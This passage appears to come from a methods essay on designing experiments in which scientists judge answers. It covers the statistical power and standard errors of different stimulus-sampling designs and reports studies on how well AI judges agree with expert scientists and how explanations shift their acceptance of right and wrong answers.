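where p is the number of scientists and q is the total number of answers. S is how much the effect varies between scientists, A is how much the answers vary, and E is the remaining variation. If the researchers divide the scientists into groups that each judge different answers, g is the number of groups.

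In one of Judd and colleagues' illustrations, S is 0.1, A is 0.3 and E is 0.4, as shares of the total variation. The remaining 0.2 is variation in how generously each person rates overall, which cancels out because everyone rates both kinds of answer. If 24 scientists all judge the same 20 answers, the standard error is 2√(0.0042 + 0.0150 + 0.0008), or 0.28 standard deviations. The answers account for three-quarters of the total under the square root.

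The table applies the formula to other designs. Each scientist judges 20 answers in all of them.

| Scientists | Different answers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 0.28 |
| 48 | 20 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 0.24 |
| 24, in two groups | 40 | 0.22 |
| 24, in four groups | 80 | 0.19 |

Twenty-four scientists who judge 80 different answers between them provide a more precise estimate than any number of scientists who all judge the same 20. Giving each of the four specialties its own questions therefore improves precision as well as matching scientists to what they know. It takes no more of the scientists' time, but researchers have to prepare four times as many answers.

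With 20 answers, a study would detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) only about half the time, even with unlimited scientists. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* explains that, in general, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit, which depends on the sample of items and may be low.

These figures are for a design in which each answer appears in only one version. If researchers write several versions of each answer and rotate them between scientists, differences between questions in overall acceptability cancel out, and only differences in the size of the effect remain. If those make up 0.05 of the 0.3, the standard error with 24 scientists and 20 questions falls from 0.28 to 0.17. Planted errors make such versions possible, which is a strong reason to use them.

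The choice of answers also affects how widely the results apply. Palod and colleagues gave every participant the same four problems to compare the groups directly, and drew four more at random so that the findings wouldn't depend on a few hand-picked ones. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that anyone repeating such an experiment use new items, and often more of them.

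### Whether AI judges can replace the experts

Preparing 80 answers and recruiting 24 specialists is expensive. AI models could do the judging instead, but so far their judgements don't match those of scientists very well. Zhao and colleagues tested this with SciArena-Eval, a set of 2,000 SciArena votes in which a researcher had clearly preferred one of two answers. The best AI judge, o3, picked the same answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 scored 63.2%. Two human experts agreed on 82% of the SciArena pairs that Zhao and colleagues had re-judged, although those included ties. The AI judges are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

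Bao and colleagues found even weaker agreement in their survey of 6,749 scientists. They tested AI judges on pairs of research ideas that a scientist had rated differently. Two of the strongest ready-made judges picked the idea the scientist considered more likely to be true only 55% of the time. A model the team trained on the scientists' ratings did so 67% of the time in both biology and social science, and it matched their judgments of novelty up to 69% of the time.

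Bao and colleagues compare these results with the 61% agreement between reviewers of conference papers, but the comparison doesn't show that the trained model can replace an expert. The reviews covered whole papers and came from different people, whereas the model predicted how one scientist would order a few short ideas. Training it also took thousands of expert ratings, so a new study of reasoning and correctness would still need scientists.

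Explanations can also sway AI judges. Cai and colleagues gave 14 of these judges questions about images, such as medical scans and charts, and changed the explanation for each answer while keeping the answer the same.

| What the AI judges saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Answer with a plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Answer with step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |

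On average, the explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, without clearly improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Irons and colleagues found much the same pattern in people. But the effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* shows that the effect of seeing an answer's reasoning can depend on the judge. On one set of factual questions, its figures imply that seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that a small model, Qwen3-8B, accepted from 50% to 86%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 29% to 8%, but the model also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Researchers who used one of these models as a substitute for scientists would therefore reach opposite conclusions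 about whether reasoning makes people credulous or sceptical, depending on which model they chose.

AI models can still help to prepare the study. They can draft the four versions of each answer, look for ambiguous questions and solve the problems independently to check the reference answers. Chandra and colleagues' experience suggests that the best models may be better at this than the specialists. But a model that catches errors scientists would overlook is a poor substitute for them as a judge, because the study is meant to find out which errors scientists miss.
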